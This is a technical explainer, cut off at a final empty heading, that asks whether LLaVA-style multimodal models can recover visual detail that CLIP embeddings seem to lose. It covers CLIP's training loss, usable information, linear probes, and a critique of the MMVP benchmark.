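# Can a multimodal language model recover visual detail that CLIP embeddings appear to lose?

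## How CLIP's image features reach the language model, and what counts as lost

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many of the openly available ones share a design. A vision encoder, which other researchers have usually already trained for another purpose, turns the image into a set of vectors. A small trained module called the projector maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model then processes them much as it processes words. The encoder has often been the image half of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching images with captions. LLaVA, which a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University introduced in April 2023, is nearly the simplest version of this design.

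CLIP is good at telling a dog from a bus, but it is known to be poor at telling a dog that faces left from one that faces right, or a mug beside a plate from a mug under it. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) found that CLIP did no better than guessing on some benchmarks that test such distinctions. The encoder may discard the detail, in which case a language model placed behind it can answer correctly only by luck. Or the encoder may keep the detail, and only CLIP's own method of comparing images with captions misses it. The first problem would call for a new encoder, and the second for better training of whatever reads the existing encoder's output. Determining which explanation is right requires an exact account of what the language model receives and what "lost" means.

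Studies usually use LLaVA-1.5, from October 2023. It is old, but its weights are public, it has few parts, and its encoder stays fixed throughout training. Papers such as *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) still use it in their experiments.

### CLIP's training and its score

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They first tried a network that predicted each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly. They then switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. This change alone made learning about four times as efficient as it was for a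 baseline that predicted the caption's words in no particular order.

A batch holds N = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a feature vector, a learned matrix maps that vector to 768 numbers (in the version that matters here), and CLIP then divides the result by its own length, so that only its direction remains. The text encoder does the same for each caption. The score of image i with caption j is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, written s(i, j), which runs from −1 to 1. Training treats each image as a multiple-choice question with N captions as the options:

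Loss (image to text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(k·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(k·s(i, j)) ]

A symmetric term measures how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two terms. The model also learns the scale factor k, which starts at about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Each batch contains 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones.

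This loss compares an image with a caption only through the cosine between one image vector and one text vector. No term compares a word with a region of the picture. If an image has the caption "a mug to the left of a plate", its vector only has to be closer to that caption than to 32,767 others. Nearly all of those describe something else entirely, so it is enough to encode a mug, a plate and perhaps a kitchen. Encoding left and right helps only when the same batch also contains "a plate to the left of a mug", which random draws from 400 million pairs will seldom supply. This is inferred from the training objective, not measured. The encoder might still represent left and right as a by-product of encoding something else, but the loss puts little pressure on it to keep that detail in the final vector.

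To classify an image without further training, CLIP embeds one text per class ("A photo of a dog.") and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues point out that this makes the text embeddings the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are not guaranteed to be the best ones, so they also fitted ordinary linear classifiers to CLIP's image features using labelled examples. On most datasets, matching images to text was 10 to 25 points less accurate than the fitted classifiers. It scored 88.4% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, and 67.9% against 80.5% on judging the sentiment of sentences rendered as images. Both methods used the same image encoder and test images, so the features contained usable information that matching to text missed.

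### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 numbers with three colour values per pixel. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, chose this size because it was the highest resolution available for a CLIP encoder. The encoder, CLIP-ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, cuts the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns the 588 pixel values of each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token, and adds a position embedding (a learned vector that marks where the square sits). The 576 patch tokens and one extra vector, called [CLS], then pass through 24 transformer layers. In each layer, attention lets every vector draw on all the others, so after many layers a patch token carries a good deal of context from the rest of the picture as well as the content of its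 own square.

CLIP takes the [CLS] vector after layer 24, the last layer of its image encoder, and maps it to the 768 numbers that it compares with text. LLaVA-1.5 instead takes the 576 patch tokens from layer 23 and drops the [CLS] vector. The corresponding defaults in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation are feature layer −2, meaning the second-to-last layer, and 576 image tokens.

The projector is a two-layer perceptron, or MLP. The first layer maps each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, a smooth nonlinearity called a GELU is applied, and the second layer maps the result to another 4,096 numbers. Including biases, the first layer has 4,198,400 parameters and the second 16,781,312, or about 21 million together. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same total. The projector processes each patch token separately, so only attention, either earlier in the encoder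 or later in the language model, can relate objects in different parts of the picture.

The output is a sequence of 576 vectors, each the same width as a word embedding in Vicuna-7B, the 32-layer chat model that answers the question. Vicuna receives the vectors in order, along with the words of the question, and encodes each vector's position in the sequence, so each patch's location in the image remains available to it.

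| Representation | Shape | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 336 × 336 × 3 | 338,688 |
| Patch tokens from layer 23 | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Projector output | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |
| [CLS] embedding (CLIP's matching only) | 768 | 768 |

The practice of taking image features from CLIP's second-to-last layer goes back to the original LLaVA. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the last two layers on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Accuracy was 90.92% with features from the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from the last. They guessed that the last layer focuses more on global, abstract properties of the image, while the one before it keeps more local detail. A gap of about one point on a single test is weak evidence for that guess, but CLIP's architecture provides a separate reason to use the earlier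 layer. CLIP's loss depends only on the [CLS] vector, which attends to the patch tokens from layer 23 as it passes through layer 24. Those tokens therefore affected the score during CLIP's training, while the patch tokens that leave layer 24 did not.

Taking features from only one layer also means the language model doesn't receive the other layers' outputs directly. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, so the full set of vectors at layer 12 contains at least as much information about the picture as the full set at layer 23. To use information from earlier layers, *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* takes features from every fourth layer and injects them into the language model at several depths.

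### Which weights the training changes

LLaVA's training has two stages. In stage 1, only the projector learns, while the weights of the encoder and the language model are frozen, or kept fixed. The data are image–caption pairs, 558,000 of them for LLaVA-1.5. The model receives an image with a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusts the projector so that the language model gives the original caption a higher probability. In stage 2, the projector and the language model learn together from 665,000 samples of instructions and questions about images, while the encoder stays frozen. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* follows the LLaVA recipe and uses a learning rate of 0.001 in stage 1 and 0.00002 in stage 2, so the projector takes steps fifty times as large in stage 1.

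Training LLaVA-1.5 therefore never changes the encoder's weights, even when the model gets a question about left and right wrong. The patch tokens hold the same information about a picture as they did before LLaVA was built. So if LLaVA-1.5 correctly answers a question that CLIP gets wrong, and prior knowledge cannot explain the answer, the detail must have been in CLIP's patch tokens. The inference is weaker for other models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, whose pretraining continued to update the encoder.

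The training data also limit what the projector and language model learn to read. For the original instruction set, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write conversations, descriptions and reasoning problems about photographs without giving it the images. They gave it human captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects, and asked for questions about counts, locations and relative positions, among other things. GPT-4 could use the boxes to write a question like "what is to the left of the car?", but it had no basis for "which way is the car pointing?" unless a caption mentioned it. LLaVA-1.5 adds several academic question-answering datasets that cover more. Even so, a detail can be in the patch tokens while almost none of the 1.2 million training samples train the projector and language model to use it.

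### Two objects with one name

People say "the CLIP embedding" for both the 768 numbers that CLIP uses for matching and the 576 × 1,024 numbers that LLaVA reads. Much confusion about lost detail comes from mixing up the two.

CLIP computes the [CLS] embedding by passing the output of layer 23 through layer 24 and a final matrix. Two images with the same layer 23 output, including the [CLS] vector, must therefore have the same [CLS] embedding. But images with the same [CLS] embedding can still differ throughout their patch tokens, because layer 24 and the final matrix may not carry the difference into the embedding's 768 numbers. CLIP-blind pairs are visibly different images with nearly the same [CLS] embedding, which LLaVA does not use. Their similarity there may be a warning sign about the patch tokens, since the same network produced both, but it does not prove anything about them.

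The [CLS] embedding and the patch tokens also differ greatly in size. The [CLS] embedding has one number for every 441 pixel values. In half precision, which uses two bytes per number, it occupies 1,536 bytes, compared with 338,688 bytes of pixels, so a vast number of different pictures must share each possible vector. The patch tokens contain 589,824 numbers, 1.7 times as many as the picture has pixel values, so their size doesn't force them to lose any detail. But the encoder can still lose detail by producing the same 589,824 numbers for two different pictures.

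### Strict loss

Suppose the question is fixed, for example "Is the mug to the left of the plate?", and the picture varies. X is the picture, Y is the correct answer, Z is the patch tokens and P is the projector's output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is before the picture is seen. It is one bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally common. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, and the mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that X removes.

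The data processing inequality is a theorem about this quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it in the form that is useful here: for any function t, the processed data t(X) cannot have higher mutual information with Y than X itself has. The encoder computes Z from X, and the projector computes P from Z. Neither of them has access to the question, which enters only at the language model. Applying the theorem twice gives

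I(Y; P) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Suppose the image determines the answer, so that H(Y | X) = 0. There is strict loss at the encoder if H(Y | Z) > 0, meaning that the patch tokens no longer determine the answer. Neither the projector nor the language model can then restore the lost information. The theorem holds for every function, so the projector's architecture (linear or MLP), width and training time make no difference.

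A language model can often guess the answer without the visual detail by using what it already knows. In the ScienceQA experiments, text-only GPT-4 correctly answered 70.75% of the questions that came with an image, while LLaVA, which was given the images, correctly answered 88.00%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the visual detail reached the language model, unless the question can only be answered from the image.

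The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't show how close a given model comes to it. Strict loss is also of little practical use as a concept, because real features are long lists of decimals, and two different pictures almost never produce identical lists. If the lists differ only in the sixth decimal place of a few numbers, the answer is formally still determined, although no network anyone could train would find it there. Taken literally, strict loss hardly ever happens in a continuous representation, so learning that none occurred tells us very little. Mutual information is also notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional variables, as Xu and colleagues note, and these features have 589,824 dimensions. A more useful measure would capture what a particular model can extract from the features.

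### Usable information

Xu and colleagues supply one. They begin with a set V of permitted readers, which they call a predictive family. Each reader f takes the data and returns a probability for every possible answer. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all networks of a certain size. For a given V they define:

- H_V(Y | X), the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any reader in V can reach, which is the uncertainty left for the best permitted reader once it has the data;
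- H_V(Y | ∅), the same quantity for readers that get no data;
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), the usable information.

The definition requires that a reader can always ignore its input, so extra data never hurts and usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function, but it can be lower, even zero, when V is smaller.

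"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" uses encryption as an example. With unlimited computation, an encrypted message and its plain text can each be worked out from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to know about the message. But for a reader who cannot break the cipher, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, while the plain text has plenty. Decryption is therefore a form of processing that greatly increases usable information.

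Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats the description. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing is violated, since a feature only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds, but the corresponding statement about usable information is false. A projector therefore can't add to the information CLIP's patch tokens hold about the picture, but it can make that information far easier for a language model to read, or make it harder.

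Whether a detail counts as lost therefore depends on the method used to extract it from CLIP's features. Researchers have used at least three: CLIP's own text vectors, linear classifiers fitted to labelled examples, and a projector combined with a language model. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a corresponding distinction between an encoder bottleneck, where the features lack the information, and an extraction bottleneck, where the features contain it but the language model fails to extract it. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues use "information loss" more loosely, for any degradation across the projector. They note in a footnote that some of what they measure, such as changes in which images lie near each other, might more strictly count as a discrepancy between representations than as true loss.

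Usable information is defined in terms of the best reader in V, but in practice one has only the reader that training produced, a point *Data Checklist* makes about neural networks. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* adds that the estimate assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution. Testing LLaVA-1.5 on a benchmark unlike its instruction data breaks that assumption, so a low score there may reflect the training rather than the features.

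### Four small cases

The distinctions are easiest to see with a handful of numbers.

Take the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), and suppose they represent a dog facing left and the same dog facing right. Their cosine is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, which by the usual standard makes them nearly identical. Yet a reader that checks the sign of the second number tells them apart every time. Scaling both to length 1, as CLIP does, changes nothing important: the second coordinates become about +0.05 and −0.05. If some caption's vector pointed along the second axis, its cosines with the two images would differ by 0.1, and at CLIP's maximum scale factor of 100 that is enough to favour the correct image by odds of about 22,000 to 1. A high cosine between two images does not, then, prevent even CLIP's own kind of score from separating them. What is needed is a caption vector that points the right way,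 and the text encoder may not produce one. (Two points are a kind example, of course. If the second number also moved up and down by 5 with the lighting, a gap of 1 would be very hard to use.)

Now let the features be two numbers a and b, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the answer be y = ab, which means yes when the signs agree and no when they differ. The features determine the answer completely. But neither a nor b alone is correlated with y, so a linear probe fitted in the standard way ends up with zero weights and gives a probability of 50% for every case. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. (A line drawn by hand can get three of the four cases right, but no line gets all four.) An MLP with two hidden units gets every case right. One unit computes a + b when that is positive, the other computes −(a + b) when that is positive,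 and their sum minus 1 equals y. A linear probe given that sum also gets every case right, so the usable information rises from zero to one bit, even though the sum is computed from a and b alone.

Next, suppose the encoder gives the mug-on-the-left and mug-on-the-right pictures exactly the same features. A reader that works by fixed rules must give both pictures the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. A reader that tosses a coin for each picture gets both right a quarter of the time, and no reader can do so more often, whatever its size or training. This is strict loss, the only one of the four cases in which the encoder alone makes the answer impossible to recover.

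Finally, suppose an image has two patches, one showing a mug with the feature (1, 0) and one showing a plate with the feature (0, 1). The sequence is (1, 0), (0, 1) when the mug is on the left and (0, 1), (1, 0) when the plate is. The first vector therefore identifies the object on the left, but averaging the two vectors gives (0.5, 0.5) for both images. The encoder kept the left-right order, and averaging strictly destroyed it, so nothing downstream can recover it. Li, Koh and Du point out that methods that replace CLIP's [CLS] vector with an average or a weighted sum of patch tokens do not preserve the tokens' order. With real patch tokens, some position information may survive averaging, because CLIP adds a position embedding to each patch before the first layer. Even so, an experiment that averages the patch tokens before testing them tests less information than LLaVA's language model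 receives.

### What a linear probe can establish

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features to test whether some property can be read from them. For example, a researcher might run a few thousand pictures through the encoder, fit a classifier to predict "left" or "right" from the features, and test it on pictures it was not fitted to. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed the method for studying what the successive layers of a network contribute. In its experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier at deeper layers. By the data processing inequality, deeper layers cannot contain more information about the class than earlier ones, but a linear classifier could use more of it.

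Radford and colleagues chose linear probes over retraining the whole network because linear probes are more limited. Retraining adapts the features to each task, which can hide failures of the original training. A linear classifier can do little adapting, so those failures show. This limitation also affects how the results should be interpreted.

If a probe succeeds on pictures it was not trained on, the property can be read from the features, which rules out strict loss at least to the extent of the probe's accuracy. The test needs new pictures because a linear classifier on 1,024 features can generally fit any labelling of up to 1,025 pictures, even a random one, and a probe on all 589,824 numbers of the patch tokens could do so for more than half a million. Even when a probe easily finds a direction in the features that encodes the property, the language model may not use it.

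A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. The property may be absent from the features, or present in a form that no linear classifier can use, as with y = ab. The researcher may also have averaged it away before applying the probe, or collected too few examples for the probe to find it. A more flexible probe narrows the possibilities. But it can also do more of the computation needed to extract the property, so its success is weaker evidence of how readily a language model could do the same.

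Comparing a probe with a full model can also mislead because the probe has trained on the tested task, often with images from the same source as the test. LLaVA-1.5 usually has not, and relies on what it learned from its instruction data. If the probe scores 95% and the model 60%, the detail was in the features and the model failed to use it, but part of the gap may come from the probe's training on the task. Measuring that part requires training the model on the task too and seeing how much of the gap remains.

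### Pair accuracy

Tests of fine visual detail often use pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. Both pictures come with the same question or the same two captions, and the right answer for one is wrong for the other. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both pictures right. A model that guesses between the two answers independently for each picture gets 25%. Prior knowledge doesn't help, because it favors the same answer for both pictures. For example, a model that always answers "left" gets half of the individual pictures right but none of the pairs.

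Individual accuracy and pair accuracy constrain each other. If a model answers a fraction *a* of individual pictures correctly, its pair accuracy lies between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. At 75% individual accuracy, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

Pair accuracy can also fall far below the 25% expected from random guessing, even if the model has no bias towards wrong answers. To get a pair right, the caption "left" must have the higher cosine with one picture and the caption "right" with the other. That happens only if the plane on which the two captions tie passes between the two image vectors. When the image vectors have a cosine of 0.995, as in the example of the dog, the angle between them is less than 6 degrees, and a plane through the origin in a random direction separates them only about 3% of the time. Half of those times, the captions are matched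 to the wrong pictures. If the difference between the two caption vectors were unrelated to left and right, pair accuracy would therefore be around 1.6%, and both pictures would get the same answer nearly every time.

A score close to zero is thus a sign that the reader barely responds to the difference between the pictures, but it doesn't show why. The two image vectors may be exactly equal, in which case any captions would give this score, or they may be 6 degrees apart, with a caption poorly aligned with the difference between them.

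## Image pairs that CLIP encodes as nearly identical

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that a language model cannot recover the visual detail CLIP loses. Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of images that look plainly different to a person but that CLIP encodes as nearly identical. They wrote simple questions about the differences and tested multimodal models from 2023 on them. Most of the models did worse than guessing. Tong and colleagues concluded that the models fail because CLIP's vision encoder does not capture the relevant details. The scores have held up well, but the case for attributing them to the encoder is much weaker.

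### Building the benchmark

To find such pairs automatically, Tong and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions, as a second measure of how much two pictures differ. From two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, they kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. The two embeddings in each pair are less than about 18 degrees apart in CLIP and more than 53 degrees apart in DINOv2.

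To build the MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark, researchers went through the pairs by hand, noted what differed, and wrote a question with two options for each pair, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are closer to open or closed. Each question is asked about both images, so the benchmark's 150 pairs give 300 questions. A model answers each question with no memory of the others and scores a point only if it gets both images in a pair right.

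Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The models' scores count only pairs with both answers correct, and by that measure the volunteers scored at least 91.4%. The best model, Gemini, got 40.7% of pairs right, and GPT-4V got 38.7%. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Bard all scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

MMVP consists of 150 image pairs found by searching for failures, so it does not measure how often CLIP confuses images. ImageNet alone has over a million images, which make more than 500 billion possible pairs.

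### Why a model can do worse than guessing

Let R be the share of pairs in which a model gets both pictures right, W the share in which it gets both wrong, and S the share in which it gives both pictures the same answer and so gets exactly one right. The three add up to 1, and individual accuracy is R + S/2. If the model gets at least half of the individual pictures right, then R is at least as large as W, and therefore

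S ≥ 1 − 2R

The original LLaVA scored 6.0%, so it gave the same answer to both pictures in at least 88% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about half, as would be expected from random guessing. It got 37 of the 150 pairs right, and guessing would get 37 or 38.

If the model gives the same answer for both pictures, the difference between them did not affect its answer. The features may have contained no information about the difference, or the language model may have answered from the words alone, for instance because butterflies in photographs usually have their wings open.

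Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the language model as the cause by changing how the answer options were presented to GPT-4V. Swapping the order of the two options changed its score from 38.7% to 40.3%, and labelling them with numbers instead of letters gave 37.3%. Most individual answers stayed the same after the swap, so GPT-4V was not simply picking the first option. Tong and colleagues took this as further evidence that the problem lies in the vision encoder rather than in the language model or its alignment with the encoder. But the swap can't detect a preference for a particular word, such as "open", because the model would still choose that word in its new position. Reordering the options also can't show whether the encoder dropped a detail or the language model ignored it.

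### CLIP's own scores, pattern by pattern

Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP without a language model. They gave GPT-4 the MMVP questions and asked it what CLIP struggled with in general. GPT-4 identified nine visual patterns: orientation, presence of specific features, state or condition, count, position, colour, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. They then rewrote some of the questions as short captions and added a few new ones so that each pattern had 15 pairs. In this second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, the model has to pick the right picture for each of two captions, and again both choices must be correct.

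Ten CLIP-type models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. The table lists six of them, with their scores on four of the patterns.

| Model and image size | Parameters (millions) | Average | Orientation | State | Colour | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 px | 428 | 19.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 px | 428 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
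| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14, 224 px | 986 | 25.2 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+, 224 px | 5,045 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14, 224 px | 877 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 224 px | 986 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 |

Tong and colleagues interpret their results as showing that larger networks and more training data help with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state, though one could argue for viewpoint as a third. More parameters do not guarantee a higher score, since EVA02 has five times as many as DFN and scores lower. The gap between OpenAI's CLIP and the other models needs careful interpretation because, as *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, the search for pairs was adversarial to the original CLIP. The benchmark is therefore bound to be harder for that model than for its successors.

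A bigger problem with using these scores to measure the vision encoder is that they also depend on the text encoder. If the text encoder gives "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" almost the same vector, CLIP will usually match both captions to the same picture, however far apart the image vectors are. A low score on MMVP-VLM may therefore result from CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use.

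Tong and colleagues' main evidence linking CLIP's failures to those of multimodal models is a correlation between their scores. They sorted the MMVP questions into the nine patterns and compared each multimodal model's score on each pattern with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP's weaknesses transfer to the models built on it.

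These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only nine points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.87, and from about 0.09 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.71. The points themselves are also unreliable. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for single patterns, since each pattern has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.67 percentage points. The two OpenAI models in the table illustrate this. They have nearly the same average, but the colour score drops from 53.3% at the smaller image size to 20.0% at the larger, and their scores across all nine patterns correlate at only 0.21. CLIP's agreement with LLaVA-1.5 is hard to interpret when its scores agree so poorly with those of its own higher-resolution version.

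Other models' correlations don't fit the explanation well either. Bard's was 0.79 and Gemini's 0.72, both higher than InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's was 0.31. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's limitations affect some closed models too. A simpler possibility is that some patterns are harder than others for almost any vision system, whatever its encoder.

Even a strong correlation would not show how much detail is lost. If, within each pattern, a language model could correctly answer half of the pairs that CLIP gets wrong, its scores would correlate perfectly with CLIP's, even though it recovered a great deal that CLIP's own comparison missed.

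### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP's features lack the detail, features from another encoder might supply it. Tong and colleagues tested this by retraining LLaVA with DINOv2 alongside CLIP. In the first version, called additive mixing, they multiplied the CLIP features by a weight α and the DINOv2 features by 1 − α, then passed the sum to the projector. They measured instruction following separately, on a benchmark from the original LLaVA paper.

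| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pair accuracy (%) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

MMVP accuracy more than triples when DINOv2 makes up 75% of the mixture, but instruction following falls with each increase in DINOv2's share. That drop is perhaps to be expected, since CLIP learned its features by matching images with text, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone.

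In the second version, interleaving, each encoder has its own projector, and the language model receives the two encoders' tokens alternately, in their original spatial order. This avoids the trade-off. LLaVA reached 16.7% on MMVP, and its instruction following rose slightly, to 82.8. The longer input does not explain the MMVP gain, because LLaVA with CLIP alone improved only from 5.5% to 6.0% when a higher resolution increased the number of image tokens from 256 to 576.

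Interleaving helped LLaVA-1.5 less. Its score rose from 24.7% (37 of 150 pairs) to 28.0% (42 pairs), even though the interleaved model used smaller images, and to 31.3% (47 pairs) at the full 336 pixels. The standard error of a score in this range is about 3.5 points, so the first gain could easily be chance. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, the score fell from 61.3 to 55.3 at the lower resolution and to 58.7 at the higher.

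These experiments show that DINOv2's features give the language model visual detail it can use, but not that CLIP's features lack that detail. The same improvement would appear if both encoders carried the detail and DINOv2 carried it in a form that a projector could more easily learn to extract. In the terms of the previous section, mixing the encoders raises usable information, which can happen without any strict loss in CLIP.

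The benchmark also favours DINOv2 because its CLIP-blind pairs were selected for having similar CLIP embeddings but dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. Pairs selected the other way round might well make CLIP look like the helpful addition.

The last row of the table fits worst with the claim that the encoder is to blame. LLaVA with DINOv2 alone scored 13.4%, well below chance. By the formula above, it gave both pictures the same answer in at least 73% of the pairs (again assuming it got half of the individual pictures right), although DINOv2 places the pictures more than 53 degrees apart. A large angle shows only that two pictures differ in some way, which may not involve the detail the question asks about. Still, a model can evidently fail MMVP even when its encoder represents the two pictures very differently.

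### The same encoder with a different reader

In Tong and colleagues' results table, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% at 336 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% at the same resolution. Both models received the same number of tokens from the same frozen CLIP encoder, so the encoder can't account for any of the difference. Tong and colleagues give this comparison little attention, though it bears directly on where the detail is lost.

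LLaVA-1.5 differs from LLaVA in everything after the CLIP encoder. LLaVA's projector is a single linear layer, while LLaVA-1.5's has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Tong and colleagues trained LLaVA on version 1.3 of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 on version 1.5. The second training stage used 158,000 instruction samples for LLaVA and 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5, and some training settings also differed. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered most. Together they raised the score by 18.7 points, while adding a second encoder to the original LLaVA raised it by 10.7.

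However, LLaVA-1.5's 24.7% is also what guessing gives. A model that used to repeat one answer for both pictures and now answers more or less at random would show the same rise without detecting any more detail. So the gain proves that the original LLaVA's 6.0% was not a measure of CLIP's features, but it doesn't prove that LLaVA-1.5 recovered the missing detail. Li, Koh and Du later provided stronger evidence of recovery, getting 50.0% on MMVP from another language model with the same frozen encoder.

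Results on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions that tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture, also suggest that the original LLaVA had problems beyond its image encoder. It scored 50.1, about the same as random guessing, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.9. CLIP is best at recognising objects, so the encoder probably did not cause the lower score.

LLaVA-1.5 can do better on MMVP without any change to its weights. Li, Koh and Du tested its 7-billion-parameter version with a decoding method that gives the image more influence over the model's choice of words. Accuracy rose by 6 points, roughly what Tong and colleagues gained by interleaving DINOv2 features. The extra correct answers must have come from information that was already reaching the language model.

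Li, Koh and Du also object that the search for pairs compared only [CLS] embeddings, whereas LLaVA reads the patch tokens. MMVP was built without checking whether the patch tokens of a CLIP-blind pair are also similar.

### What a high cosine can indicate

Suppose the [CLS] embedding were all that mattered. It would still be unclear how much a cosine of 0.95 reveals about any one detail.

Several earlier papers argued that similarities between CLIP's image embeddings are unreliable, because CLIP's training only compares images with texts and so leaves the distance between two images free to vary. Herzog and Wang (2026) answer in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that this distance is free to vary only if one considers a single text. An image vector of 768 numbers is determined by its cosines with 768 linearly independent caption vectors, because these give 768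 linear equations in 768 unknowns, which have exactly one solution. Scores against enough captions therefore also determine the cosines between images.

This partly supports Tong and colleagues. A high cosine between two images is not an accident of training, and it limits how differently any caption can score them. For unit vectors with cosine c, the scores can differ by at most √(2 − 2c), which is 0.32 at the benchmark's threshold of 0.95. But this limit is loose, since a gap of 0.1 was already decisive in the earlier example of the two dogs.

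Herzog and Wang's experiments show that cosine similarity can obscure a distinction that the embeddings contain. They classified pictures of cats and dogs using only the similarities between image embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. Accuracy was 84.2% with one labelled example of each animal and 99.7% with 16 of each. The embeddings were the same both times, so they already contained the information needed to tell cats from dogs. But the cosine also reflects similarities and differences in pose, background and lighting, and one example isn't enough to determine which similarities matter for the task, while 16 mostly are.

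Other models have the same problem. DINOv2 scored 76.2% with one example and 97.3% with 16. Herzog and Wang also compared SigLIP, which learns only from image-text pairs, with SigLIP2, which also learns by comparing images with each other. In both models, cosine similarities between images of the same class overlapped heavily with those between images of different classes, and the distributions for the two models were almost identical. Such overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn a distinction.

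In another test, which concerns detail more directly, they kept only the directions in CLIP's embedding along which the names of object classes vary most, and discarded the rest. This improved retrieval of pictures of the same class. For a ViT-L/14 model, average precision over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3. On driving scenes, however, retrieval by weather got worse by 2.3 points and retrieval by time of day by 1.0. The discarded directions had carried some information about the scene that class names don't express.

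Pictures of two similar dogs facing opposite ways may share the breed, the grass and the light, so one would expect a cosine similarity of about 0.95 whether or not the embedding records the direction. Only a model trained to read the direction from the embedding can settle whether it does. Herzog and Wang did not run this test on CLIP-blind pairs. They studied retrieval and few-shot classification, not question answering, and they say they have not strictly disproved the hypothesis they criticise.

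### Newer models on MMVP

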